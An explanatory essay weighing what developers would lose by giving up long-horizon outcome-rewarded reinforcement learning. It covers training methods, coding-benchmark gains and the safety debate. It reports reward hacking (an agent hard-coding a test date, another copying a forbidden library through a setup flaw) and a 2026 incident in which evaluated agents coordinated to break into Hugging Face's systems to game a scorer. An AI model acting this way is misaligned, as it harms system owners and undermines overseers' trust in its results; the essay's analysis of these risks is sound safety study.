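# What developers would lose by giving up long-horizon, outcome-rewarded reinforcement learning

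## What is long-horizon outcome-rewarded training, and why would anyone give it up?

Long-horizon outcome-rewarded training teaches an AI system to carry out long tasks. A developer gives a language model a job that takes dozens or hundreds of actions, such as repairing a program, and scores only the final result. If the result is good, training makes everything the model did along the way more likely next time. Developers of frontier systems (the most capable ones) use this method alongside others to build agents, which are language models that use tools, react to what they find and carry on until they finish the job. Some safety researchers want developers to give it up because rewarding only results also makes bad ways of getting them more likely.

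### From text predictor to agent

Training a language model begins with pretraining. The developer runs a vast amount of text through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make it better at predicting the next fragment of text. The model learns a lot about programming this way, but it doesn't develop any particular tendency to finish tasks. Given a bug report, it may write another one, because bug reports often follow each other on the internet.

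The next stage is usually imitation. The developer collects trajectories, each a full record of an agent's actions and observations in one attempt at a task, and trains the model to predict the actions in them. This is supervised fine-tuning, which works like pretraining on a much narrower set of data and uses no reward. The trajectories can come from people or from another model, called the teacher model. To act, the model also needs a scaffold, a program that passes its commands to a computer, returns the output and keeps some memory of what has happened.

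The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes its own attempts at tasks. An episode is one attempt, from the first action to the reward. An outcome reward depends only on how the attempt ends. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, described a supply chain of companies that build practice environments where models learn to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel.

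### One bug, forty actions

Suppose an ordinary bug makes a calendar program send its reminders an hour late after the clocks change. One of the program's four hundred automated tests fails because of the bug.

The agent lists the files and searches them for the word "reminder". At action 6 it writes a short script that reproduces the late reminder. At action 11 it edits the code that sends reminders, which fixes the failing test but breaks three others, so it undoes the edit. At action 30, after a lot of reading, it finds that the program stores "two hours ahead of Greenwich" instead of the name of the time zone. It changes that, runs the tests, and stops at action 40 with all four hundred passing. It receives a reward of 1, but would have received 0 if any test had failed.

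Now suppose the model makes eight attempts at this bug and two of them pass. In a simple version of the algorithm, each action gets a weight equal to the reward of its run minus the average reward of the group, $R - \bar{R}$. The average is 0.25, so every action in a passing run gets +0.75 and every action in a failing run gets −0.25. Training then makes the actions with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. This is crude, because the mistaken edit at action 11 gets the same credit as the discovery at action 30. Over many thousands of bugs, though, the noise tends to cancel, and a habit like reproducing the fault first becomes more common because it appears more often in runs that pass, without anyone having to know in advance that it was a good habit.

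Suppose that in the other passing run, the agent never found the fault and instead added a line that gives the right answer only for the date the test uses. The tests pass, the reward is 1, and every action in that run also gets +0.75. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what the task was for.

### The same bug under the restriction

The proposal is that a developer should train only with short episodes, process rewards or imitation. We will call that decision the restriction. Under it, the model could still be trained on the calendar bug, but would learn different things from it.

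With short episodes, the developer cuts the job into pieces and scores each one separately. One episode might present the failing test and ask which file is at fault, and another might ask for a corrected version of a single function. The model can become very good at both, but it cannot learn from the reward that a script written at action 6 helps at action 30, since no episode contains both actions. Short episodes also leave less room for reward hacking. *MONA*, which presents a training method that combines one-step optimisation with an overseer's approval, argues that hacking within a single step will more likely produce something useless than something dangerous.

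With process rewards, an overseer (a person, or a model standing in for one) scores each step without waiting for the final result. An experienced programmer would approve of reproducing the fault and reject the line of code written for one date. So the model learns to work in ways that the overseer can recognise as sensible before seeing the result. It does not learn the odd-looking move that would have worked, and if the overseer wrongly thinks the stored offset is harmless, the model learns to leave it alone.

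Imitation trains the model on a recording of somebody else's repair, so that it produces similar actions in similar situations. The model may well learn to write the script at action 6. But the training never tests whether the model's own version of the repair works, and a recording in which the teacher makes no mistakes doesn't show how to recover from one. Outcomes can also influence imitation indirectly. A developer who keeps only the recordings that ended in passing tests is using outcomes to choose the data, and a teacher model trained with outcome rewards may pass on its bad habits along with its good ones.

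### The case for giving it up

Stuhlmüller and Byun set out the argument against rewarding outcomes in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), written for Ought, a research organisation building an AI assistant for reading scientific literature. Nobody can write down an objective like "cause no side effects that we would dislike if we understood them", so developers reward a stand-in that does not fully separate what is good from what looks good. The more capable a system is, the more ways it has to exploit the difference. Ought expected that a very capable system would sooner or later compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution if that were the easiest way to a high score. The alternative is to trust a result because of the process that produced it. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work before it had been seen working, because they understood its modules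 and the plan for deploying them.

Ought's second reason has less to do with danger. Outcomes are too slow or too expensive to collect for some of the most valuable tasks, such as forecasting over decades, policy, and research on AI alignment. A developer who can only train on outcomes will get systems that are good at holding people's attention but worse at these tasks.

Brandes gave a narrower warning in late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 models had made it likely that RL was now raising models' capabilities as well as shaping how they respond. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* argues that a model which imitates human text is under little pressure to surpass human ability, and has no reason to deceive strategically because its training never rewards planning ahead. Outcome rewards create both that pressure and that reason. They also make the model's written reasoning less trustworthy,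 since training strengthens whatever words lead to a right answer, whether or not those words reflect how the model reached it. Brandes would keep scaffolds and RL from human feedback, which rewards answers that people like and which he thinks adds little capability. He worries even about outcome rewards for hard mathematics, so his position is stricter than the restriction, which allows short scored problems.

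The most drastic proposal, made in *Science* by Cohen, Kolt and colleagues in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), is that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They argue that a system whose objective is to maximise its reward, and whose operators may at some point withhold that reward, has a strong incentive to take humans out of the loop if it gets the chance. They extend this argument to long-term planning agents in general. Tests are unlikely to reveal the tendency. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Berkeley centre where Cohen was a research fellow, describes the dilemma of how to learn whether a system would escape human control without giving it an opportunity to escape. The argument gives a reason not to keep lengthening training episodes, but it does not by itself show that training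 on a bug that takes forty actions to fix is dangerous, because the RL agents that most concern Cohen and colleagues plan far more effectively than people do.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating on computer-security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with each other had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Investigators from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing events. They concluded in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test's automatic scorer worked, not stealing the answers. OpenAI's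 technical report described the agents as looking for solutions, so on both accounts they were trying to score well on the test.

OpenAI reviewed the training runs and found that training had at least partly rewarded this kind of behavior. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original. It reached the original through a flaw in the set-up, copied it and received a positive reward. This general kind of cheating became more frequent over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

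That fits the safety case well, but it is not a controlled experiment, because nobody has run the same evaluation on a comparable model trained under the restriction. The evaluation was also unusual in that no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves. OpenAI reports that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the scaffold and instructions of the ordinary ChatGPT product. If so, there may be easier remedies than changing how models learn, although a remedy that depends on the scaffold gives no protection once someone replaces it.

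The incident is awkward because the same property, persistence, appears to make models both useful and dangerous. OpenAI, which stopped training the model at issue that month, calls persistence crucial for complex tasks but also finds that agents turned to more out-of-bounds methods the longer they worked. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which concerns a model in limited internal use, likewise says that long-running models can solve difficult open-ended problems, but that their persistence gives them more opportunities to do things nobody wanted.

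### Would the restricted model be safer?

Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, doubts that this kind of training justifies the worst fears about it. Speaking for himself in an interview with 80,000 Hours in June 2026, he said that developers might run RL over a week or a month at most, not a year. We would then naturally expect a system that grabs reward within that week or month, whereas a plan to take over the world needs a much longer-lived goal. Shah allows that short-range deception could generalise into something worse, but he doesn't expect it by default. The Hugging Face attack is roughly the kind of trouble he predicts, which is somewhat reassuring about takeover, though such attacks are still harmful.

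Even if outcome rewards are risky, giving them up might lead developers to build more dangerous models, which seems a more damaging objection to the restriction. Suppose a developer needs an agent that can fix sixty bugs in a hundred. A medium-sized model trained with outcome rewards might manage this, but without them the developer might need a far larger pretrained model. If the danger depends mostly on how capable the underlying model is, the larger model is more dangerous, and anyone who later drops the restriction can add RL to it. Agents also learn some things from outcome rewards that they need to be competent, such as a working sense of their own abilities, and developers would have to find another way to teach them.

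One reader who replied to *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* held a version of this view. For a given level of ability, he preferred a weaker text generator with more RL, because more of the reasoning then happens in words that people can read. Another reader objected that the words are only a projection of a computation that stays as hidden as before. Brandes answered that the comparison should not hold ability fixed, because the first priority is to keep ability below a dangerous level, and only then does it make sense to ask which method is safer.

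Much of the disagreement depends on what a restricted developer would do next. If it accepts a weaker agent, it loses ability but probably does gain safety. If it builds a bigger model to make up the difference, it mostly needs more computing power, and the safety gain is doubtful.

### How process-based training went out of fashion

A few years ago, the safer option also seemed to involve little loss of performance. Anthropic wrote in an early statement of its views on safety that process-oriented learning might be the most promising path to safe systems up to and somewhat beyond human level. In 2023, OpenAI researchers found that rewarding the steps of a mathematical solution worked better than rewarding the final answer, though they did not know whether this would hold outside mathematics.

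Even so, Ought had conceded the main difficulty from the start, which was that training the whole system end to end could almost always produce better results on any single measure. Computer vision and language processing both began with structured, understandable systems, and end-to-end training later replaced them. In 2022, Ought still thought either approach could prevail.

Developers then built models that reason at length before answering, and outcome rewards worked extremely well on them. By 2025 many people, including some who cared a great deal about safety, were saying that process-based RL was uncompetitive and hardly worth advocating. This view was easier to hold because some of the predicted harms were slow to arrive. The models' reasoning stayed mostly legible, and when they hacked a reward, they tended to say so in their reasoning. In the July 2026 attack, OpenAI found, the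 agents were still highly explicit about trying to fool the scorer. Their legible reasoning helped the investigators afterwards but did not prevent the attack.

People who followed the debate inside the laboratories disagree about how much consensus there ever was. Many at OpenAI favoured outcome rewards on safety grounds, because rewarding individual steps of reasoning pressures a model to make its reasoning look nice. Google DeepMind may have had five or ten committed advocates of process rewards among its thousands of employees. Some of them never objected to outcome rewards on short tasks with checkable answers. They were concerned about long tasks with no clear test of success, and they consider the question unsettled for those tasks.

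### What "cost" means

Calling a safer way to build a system "uncompetitive" means that a developer who chooses it loses ability, money or time. This loss is usually called the alignment tax. The LessWrong entry *Alignment Tax* describes the two extremes. With no tax, the safe system is just as good, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe one. With the maximum tax, making the system safe destroys all its performance. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, divides the tax into worse performance, extra development expense and delayed deployment in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

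Leike's components all describe the developer's side. For the restriction, it helps to track lost capability, lost revenue, lost time, and the benefits that other people forgo. These overlap, so they should not be added together. If a restricted agent repairs 50 of 100 bugs and a rival's agent repairs 65, the capability loss is 15 bugs. The revenue loss comes from customers who leave because of those bugs. The time loss is the number of months the restricted developer takes to reach 65, which is another measure of the same capability gap. The loss to everyone else depends on the rival. If the rival keeps selling its agent, the public can still get those 15 bugs repaired, but if every developer accepts the restriction, they may stay broken. One of the benefits at stake is automated alignment research, which uses AI systems to help make AI safe, so the restriction could also set back safety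 work.

The direct way to measure the first of these losses is to train two copies of the same model, one with long-horizon outcome rewards and one under the restriction, and test both on the same tasks. No frontier developer is known to have published such a comparison. Comparing a company's newest agent with its previous one is no substitute, because the newer agent usually also has better pretraining, data and scaffolding, so the improvement can't all be attributed to RL.

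## How much does long-horizon reinforcement learning add to coding agents?

In published experiments on open-weight models, long-horizon RL has raised the share of software problems that an agent solves on its first attempt by about 4 to 19 percentage points. The smallest gain came from a model that had already been trained to imitate a large set of successful repairs, and the largest gains came from models with little or no such training. None of these experiments is the direct comparison that frontier developers have yet to publish, but each tests the same starting model before and after RL, so differences in pretraining can't explain the gains.

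### What the benchmark measures

Most of the experiments report scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects that OpenAI introduced in August 2024. Each problem consists of an issue reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the project's code from before the fix. The agent explores the code, edits it and submits a change. A program then runs tests that fail on the original code but should pass once the bug is fixed, along with tests that already passed and should still pass. The agent solves the problem only if every test passes, and its score is the percentage of problems it solves.

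These repairs are about the size of the calendar bug. In *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026), two strong models attempted thousands of similar problems. Most of the successful runs took between 20 and 60 turns, where a turn is one action and the output it returns. A score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would handle projects that would take a skilled person weeks.

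### The training loop

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) describe their training method in unusual detail in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-parameter open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). They kept 7,249 of the 21,336 repair tasks in a public collection, dropping those with unclear descriptions, very large repairs or tests whose results varied between runs. Training then repeats four steps.

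1. Draw 300 tasks and let the current model make ten complete attempts at each. Every attempt runs in its own copy of the project and lasts at most 40 turns.
2. Run the tests on each finished attempt and give it a reward of 1 or 0, as with the calendar bug.
3. Compare each attempt with the other attempts at the same task, which gives a number called its advantage.
4. Adjust the weights to favour actions from attempts with a high advantage, then return to step 1 with the adjusted model.

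In the calendar example, the advantage was simply $R - \bar{R}$. Golubev and colleagues use a refined form of a common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which also divides by the spread of rewards within the group:

$$\hat{A}^{(i)} = \frac{R^{(i)} - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R + \delta}$$

Here $R^{(i)}$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\delta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

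Suppose two of the ten attempts pass. The average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.2)/0.4 = +2$ and each failing one gets $(0 - 0.2)/0.4 = -0.5$. If nine of the ten pass, each pass gets only +0.33 and the single failure gets −3. The largest advantages, positive or negative, therefore go to rare successes on hard tasks and rare failures on easy ones. If all ten pass or all ten fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

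Step 4 discourages large changes to the model. For each fragment of text, the algorithm divides its probability under the updated model by its probability when it was sampled. Once this ratio rises above 1.3 in a successful attempt, or falls below 0.8 in a failed one, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the training objective. Ten attempts are a noisy sample, so without these thresholds one lucky run could change the model a lot.

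Golubev and colleagues subtract a length penalty from the outcome reward in this experiment, so the reward does not depend on the outcome alone. The penalty starts at ten turns and reaches a full point at the 40-turn limit, so a repair that succeeds on the last turn earns no more reward than a quick failure.

Long-horizon reinforcement learning doesn't require enormous computing power. Together AI and the Agentica team trained the coding agent *DeepSWE* (2025) on 4,500 tasks in six days, using 64 graphics processors.

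### What the comparisons found

Song and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on successful runs by two teacher models and then applied RL. They repeated the experiment on a 4-billion-parameter model. Together AI applied RL directly to Qwen3-32B, without imitation training first. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes a way to build coding tasks on a very large scale and includes an RL run on another Qwen model. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) started from a much stronger model, Kimi K2.7 Code, which has a trillion parameters and which its developer, Moonshot AI, had already trained for coding. They added RL on 1,700 tasks.

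| Experiment | Starting model | Benchmark | Before training | After imitation | After RL | Episode limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golubev and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | SWE-bench Verified | 11.4% | 20.5% | 39.0% | 40 turns, later 80 |
| Together AI | Qwen3-32B | SWE-bench Verified | 23% | – | 42.2% | 100 turns (in testing) |
| Song and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | SWE-bench Verified | 6.2% | 57.8% | 61.4% | 150 turns |
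| Song and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | SWE-bench Verified | – | 27.6% | 33.4% | 150 turns |
| *SWE-Universe* | Qwen3-30B-A3B | SWE-Bench Multilingual | about 32% | – | 42.0% | multi-turn |
| Mehta and colleagues | Kimi K2.7 Code | SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | – | 64.8% | 262,144 tokens |
| Mehta and colleagues | Kimi K2.7 Code | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | – | 82.0% | 262,144 tokens |

A dash marks a stage with no separate score. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. SWE-Bench Pro contains harder repairs that involve several files, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 contains command-line jobs in fields such as system administration and data science.

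A developer under the restriction could still use imitation, so the useful comparison is between the imitation and RL columns. The difference is 3.6 points for the larger model that Song and colleagues trained and 18.5 points for Golubev and colleagues' model. However, Golubev and colleagues tested the imitation-trained model with a context (the amount of text a model can take in at once) half as long as the final model's. At equal context, the first stage of RL raised the score from 20.5% to 35.7%, so 15.2 points is the cleaner estimate.

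The Kimi gains measure what an extra round of RL adds, because Moonshot AI had used RL on an earlier model, Kimi K2, and had very probably already used it on this one. A developer who had never used RL would presumably lose more than these gains. The improvement on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is statistically significant, but the one on SWE-Bench Pro, 35 more solved problems out of 731, is not significant by itself.

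Mehta and colleagues also tested the model on twenty jobs that each require building a complete system. Experts estimate that some of these would take up to 400 hours. The model completed one job before the extra training and five afterwards, although none of the training tasks were that large. Twenty jobs is a tiny sample, most of the scores come from single runs, and the researchers' employer, Surge AI, built the training tasks. But if the result holds up, training on moderately long episodes also helps with much longer ones.

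### How far to discount the scores

OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 after its audit found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training. A high score may therefore partly reflect memory. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82, or a sixth of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct repairs.

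Faulty tests and memorised repairs distort comparisons between two companies' models more than comparisons of one model before and after RL. In the second case, the tests and whatever the model memorised in pretraining stay the same. But RL could make the model better at retrieving a repair it had memorised, which would inflate the apparent gain.

Golubev and colleagues provide a partial check by also testing their models on problems from two recent months that they had kept out of training. At equal context, the first stage of RL added 14.0 points on the May problems and 10.2 on the June ones, compared with 15.2 on SWE-bench Verified. So most of the gain also appears on fresh problems. The percentages imply only about forty problems in each month's set, so I wouldn't read much into the difference between the two months.

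In the second stage, Golubev and colleagues doubled both the context length and the turn limit. This added 3.3 points on SWE-benchVerified, but on the fresh problems the score fell by 1.5 points for May and rose by 0.5 for June, both within the noise. Raising the turn limit from 40 to 80 may not matter much when most repairs take fewer than 60 turns.

### Why the gain shrinks after strong imitation

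A weak model can improve a lot by correcting simple mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B failed mainly because it formatted its commands badly. It wrote sensible edits in a form the scaffold couldn't read, or issued several commands at once when the scaffold accepted only one. Golubev and colleagues trained it to imitate 6,548 of the model's own successful runs, which nearly doubled its score without any teacher model but still left a lot of room for RL to improve it.

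Song and colleagues prepared their model far better, training it on recordings of two strong coding agents, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6. Its score rose from 6.2% to 57.8% as the number of training examples grew to about 60,000, though gains had begun to slow by 48,000. Such recordings already contain many of the searching and testing habits that a model would otherwise have to discover through RL. How far imitation could go without teachers that had learned from outcomes is a separate question.

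A strong model also gets less information from each group of attempts. When Song and colleagues ran their teacher models on the public task collections, most tasks turned out to be ones that the teachers either always solved or never solved. RL learns only from tasks with mixed results. If each attempt passes with probability $q$, then all $G$ attempts in a group have the same result with probability

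$$q^G + (1-q)^G.$$

If a model solves a task one time in ten, every attempt would fail in 35% of groups of ten, the size in the Golubev experiment, and in 66% of groups of four, the size Song and colleagues used. The model would learn nothing from those groups.

Partial credit is one way around this. Mehta and colleagues reward the fraction of requirements that an attempt meets, so an attempt that meets 3 of 12 scores 0.25. Better attempts can then score higher than worse ones even when every attempt in a group fails. An attempt scores zero if it breaks something that used to work. Partial credit is still an outcome reward, because attempts are scored only at the end, and it may be part of the reason Kimi kept improving from such a high starting point.

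The extra RL suits the kind of mistake that Kimi was making. Before the extra RL, Kimi's median failed run on a benchmark of feature requests passed 86% of the relevant tests. In one task with twenty requirements, it built nearly the whole feature but put two functions in the wrong place, so it failed 16 of 137 tests. The version with extra RL put them where the specification asked and passed all 137. That version also took a median of 98 steps on the benchmark, down from 150.

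Some of the variation between experiments comes from technique. Early in the RL run by Song and colleagues, about a fifth of attempts hit the limit on turns or text before the agent submitted anything, and roughly a quarter of those had already fixed the bug. These attempts received no reward, and performance declined until the researchers made the agent submit at the limit and gave half the usual reward for a correct repair. Together AI tried RL on four versions of Qwen3-32B that had first been trained to imitate Anthropic's Claude models, and saw no improvement after 100 rounds. A small gain from RL after imitation can therefore mean that there was little left to learn or that the training recipe was poor.

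*ExecCritic* (2026) reports gains from RL in a related skill, writing tests that fail on faulty code and pass on the repaired code. Imitation raised the agent's success rate to 39.6%, with diminishing returns, and RL then raised it to 62.2%. This is probably because RL checks the agent's own attempts, which imitation never does. RL may therefore still add a lot after imitation levels off.

### New ability or greater reliability?

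A higher score can mean that the agent solves problems it could never solve before, or that it more often solves problems it used to solve occasionally. The difference matters for the restriction because developers can improve reliability in other ways. For example, if a restricted agent fixes a bug in one attempt out of eight, a developer can run it eight times and keep the attempt that works, but more attempts won't help if the agent never fixes the bug.

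Researchers tell the two apart by comparing pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts does. If $c$ out of $n$ recorded attempts succeed, the usual estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

With two successes in ten attempts, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 78%. If RL only makes a model more reliable, the original model's pass@$k$ should catch up with the RL-trained model's as $k$ grows.

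*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) traces the reliability view to work on mathematics. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that a base model catches up with an RL-trained one on mathematics if it gets enough attempts, which suggests that RL had mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach.

Some of the coding evidence supports the same conclusion. Song and colleagues ran both of their models eight times on each problem and used another model to choose the most promising repair. The imitation-trained agent scored 70.2% and the RL-trained agent 70.8%, which narrowed the gap from 3.6 points to 0.6. A restricted developer could apparently recover most of this gain by running the agent eight times instead of once and choosing among the results. Choosing is the harder part, and the model that Song and colleagues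 used for it had learned from recorded test results.

Golubev and colleagues found no such convergence. Their starting model solved 31.0% of problems in at least one of ten attempts, the imitation-trained version solved 43.0%, and the final model solved 58.4%. The final model did better with one attempt (39.0%) than the starting model did with ten. This looks like new ability, but ten attempts may be too few for the starting model to catch up. Also, a model that can't format its commands is held back by a fairly superficial problem.

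Zhai and colleagues ran a cleaner test. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a search tool, once by imitation and once by RL, on the same 200 questions. They then gave each version 64 attempts per question. Of 100 questions that required two searches in sequence, such as finding out who directed a film and then looking up that person's nationality, the original model could answer 77, the RL-trained version 81 and the imitation-trained version 73. On mathematics problems, which neither version was trained on, RL did not change the number solved.

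The claim that RL expanded the set of answerable questions is less certain than it sounds. Only six questions were answerable by one of the original and RL-trained models but not the other. Five of those favoured RL, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. The evidence for RL over imitation is stronger. Nine questions were answerable only by the RL-trained model and one only by the imitation-trained model, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. Both comparisons tested a small model on answering questions, so the results may not apply to a large model repairing software.

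Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, also found that RL-trained agents stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew, on four interactive benchmarks that included coding and database queries. When they examined the individual actions of a 4-billion-parameter model, they found that RL had mainly taught it to recover from errors. In the same situation midway through a coding task, the RL-trained model chose a better next action than the original model only 46.8% of the time, which is no improvement. When the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand, it chose better 67.3% of the time and went on to finish 38.5% of those tasks, against 22.9% for the original.

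This partly explains why the two sides disagree. Suppose a task takes forty steps, and at each step an agent has probability $p$ of either acting well or later repairing the damage. With $p = 0.7$, it completes the task about once in 1.6 million attempts. With $p = 0.95$, it succeeds about once in eight. Each step is only somewhat more reliable, but nobody will run the first agent 1.6 million times, so in practice the second has a new ability. When a model answers a mathematics problem in one go, it gets no outside feedback to help it recover from mistakes, so the older finding may well hold there.

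I think this makes the reliability view less reassuring for a restricted developer. Repeated attempts can replace RL on tasks short enough that the weaker agent sometimes succeeds, provided there is a good way to recognise success, but they become hopeless as tasks get longer. Zhu and colleagues found a corresponding pattern when they varied the number of turns. The RL-trained agents were well ahead when they had plenty of turns, but their advantage shrank when they had few, and on some tasks it reversed. The restriction would therefore matter much more to customers who leave an agent to work alone for hours than to those who want quick edits under close supervision, who might hardly notice it.

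## Can imitation of recorded agent runs replace it?

On ordinary software repairs, imitation can replace most of what long-horizon RL adds if the developer has a stronger agent to copy. One agent trained only by imitation solves 64.0% of SWE-bench Verified, slightly more than the 61.4% that Song and colleagues reached by adding RL to imitation. But the recordings in such experiments come from stronger models, which their developers have usually trained with outcome rewards, and a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy.

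### How a recording becomes training data

A teacher model first attempts thousands of tasks, and the scaffold saves everything the teacher writes and everything the computer returns. In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 five attempts at each of 25,000 repair tasks, with up to 100 turns per attempt. They kept the 71,498 runs that passed every test.

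Most groups filter in other ways too. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) used at most three runs per task, because repeated easy successes made the student worse. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) threw out runs in which the teacher hit the step limit, changed no code, misused the editing tool three times or edited the test files.

The student then learns to predict the teacher's text, one token at a time. It reads the computer's replies as well, but Ludwig and colleagues leave those tokens out of the training objective, since an agent never has to write them. In the calendar example, the student would read the output of the failing test but train only on the teacher's reasoning and commands. For a run of $T$ turns, training minimises

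$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j} \log \pi_\theta\left(a_{t,j} \mid s_t, a_{t,<j}\right).$$

Here $s_t$ is everything that happened before turn $t$, $a_{t,j}$ is the $j$-th token of the teacher's action, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the student gives that token. A token that the student gives probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, while one it gives 0.1 adds 2.3, so training changes the student most where it would have acted differently from the teacher. The formula does not depend on whether the repair worked.

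### The best scores without RL

Yang and colleagues made their 50,000 tasks for $1,360 by planting bugs in working programs. In *SWE-Dev*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) collected real issues and had language models write the missing tests.

*SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do without tests. The teacher model makes an improvement near a randomly chosen function and describes it, then starts again and tries to reproduce the change from the description alone. If the second attempt reproduces six of the first change's ten lines, the run scores 0.6. This score is a rough check on quality. Generating the data and training the student cost about $2,000.

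Ludwig and colleagues trained their student in two stages. In the first stage, which used 300,000 runs, the teacher could read and edit code but not execute it, so the researchers didn't need a working installation of every project. The second stage used about 13,000 ordinary runs. A student that skipped the first stage scored 55.7% instead of 62.2%.

| Experiment | Starting model | Teacher | Runs | Teacher's score | Student's score |
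|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | DeepSeek-V3 | about 17,000 | – | 36.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5,016 | 58.2% | 40.2% |
| Shen and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | GLM-4.6 | about 25,000 | 60.8% | 49.5% |
| Ludwig and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Qwen3-Coder-480B | about 313,000 | 69.6% | 62.2% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71,498 | 73.1% | 64.0% |

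These scores are all from SWE-bench Verified, but the context lengths differ. The student that Shen and colleagues trained reached 54.2% with twice the context.

In the closest comparison between imitation and RL, Ludwig and colleagues reached 62.2% by imitation, while Song and colleagues reached 61.4% by imitation followed by RL. Both started from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The 0.8-point difference means very little, because the two groups used different teachers, data and scaffolds. Shen and colleagues also found that scores typically vary by about 1.2 points when researchers repeat the same experiment. Still, imitating a large enough set of good recordings seems to bring a model of this size to roughly the score it has reached with RL. RL might then raise the score further, as it did for Song and colleagues.

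Extra data helps less and less. When Ludwig and colleagues increased the number of first-stage tasks for a 14-billion-parameter student from 4,000 to 150,000, its score rose from 42.1% to 49.1%, an average of about 1.3 points per doubling.

Wang and colleagues also tried RL, and it did worse than imitation. With about 1,800 runs, two RL methods brought a 7-billion-parameter model to 17.2% and 17.0%, while imitating 2,000 successful runs brought it to 18.0%. However, both RL methods were offline, meaning they learned from a fixed collection of good and bad runs. The long-horizon RL in the previous section depends on fresh attempts by the model as it improves, and Wang and colleagues left that for future work.

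### What DeepSeek-R1 showed

Imitation had already outperformed RL on smaller models in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek had trained R1 by large-scale RL on problems with checkable answers, then trained smaller models to imitate it, a method called distillation. The smaller models based on Qwen2.5 learned from about 800,000 samples, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

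*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares a distilled 32-billion-parameter student with a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly by RL. The student did much better on every benchmark. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was economical and effective, but that going beyond human intelligence might still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) interprets this as a problem of exploration. A small model rarely finds a good strategy by trial and error, but it can learn to use one that it is shown. Yue and colleagues argued that RL mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions already within its reach. By contrast, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), they found that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 could solve problems beyond the reach of its base model, which they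 attribute to new reasoning patterns learned from the teacher.

Imitation doesn't always have this effect. In the search experiment by Zhai and colleagues, it slightly reduced the number of questions the model could answer. But a search agent has to react to what each search returns, while R1's students mostly solved self-contained problems.

### Small mistakes that grow

A student that learns from recordings sees only the situations its teacher got into. Suppose it makes a bad edit at action 11 of the calendar repair. The program is now broken in a way that never occurs in the recordings, so the student is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from anything it has seen.

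A classical result in imitation learning describes how bad this can get. Suppose the student makes a mistake with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step while it is still in familiar situations, and never recovers after its first mistake. A mistake at step $t$ spoils that step and all the later ones, which makes $T-t+1$ steps in total. The expected number of spoiled steps is then at most

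$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2},$$

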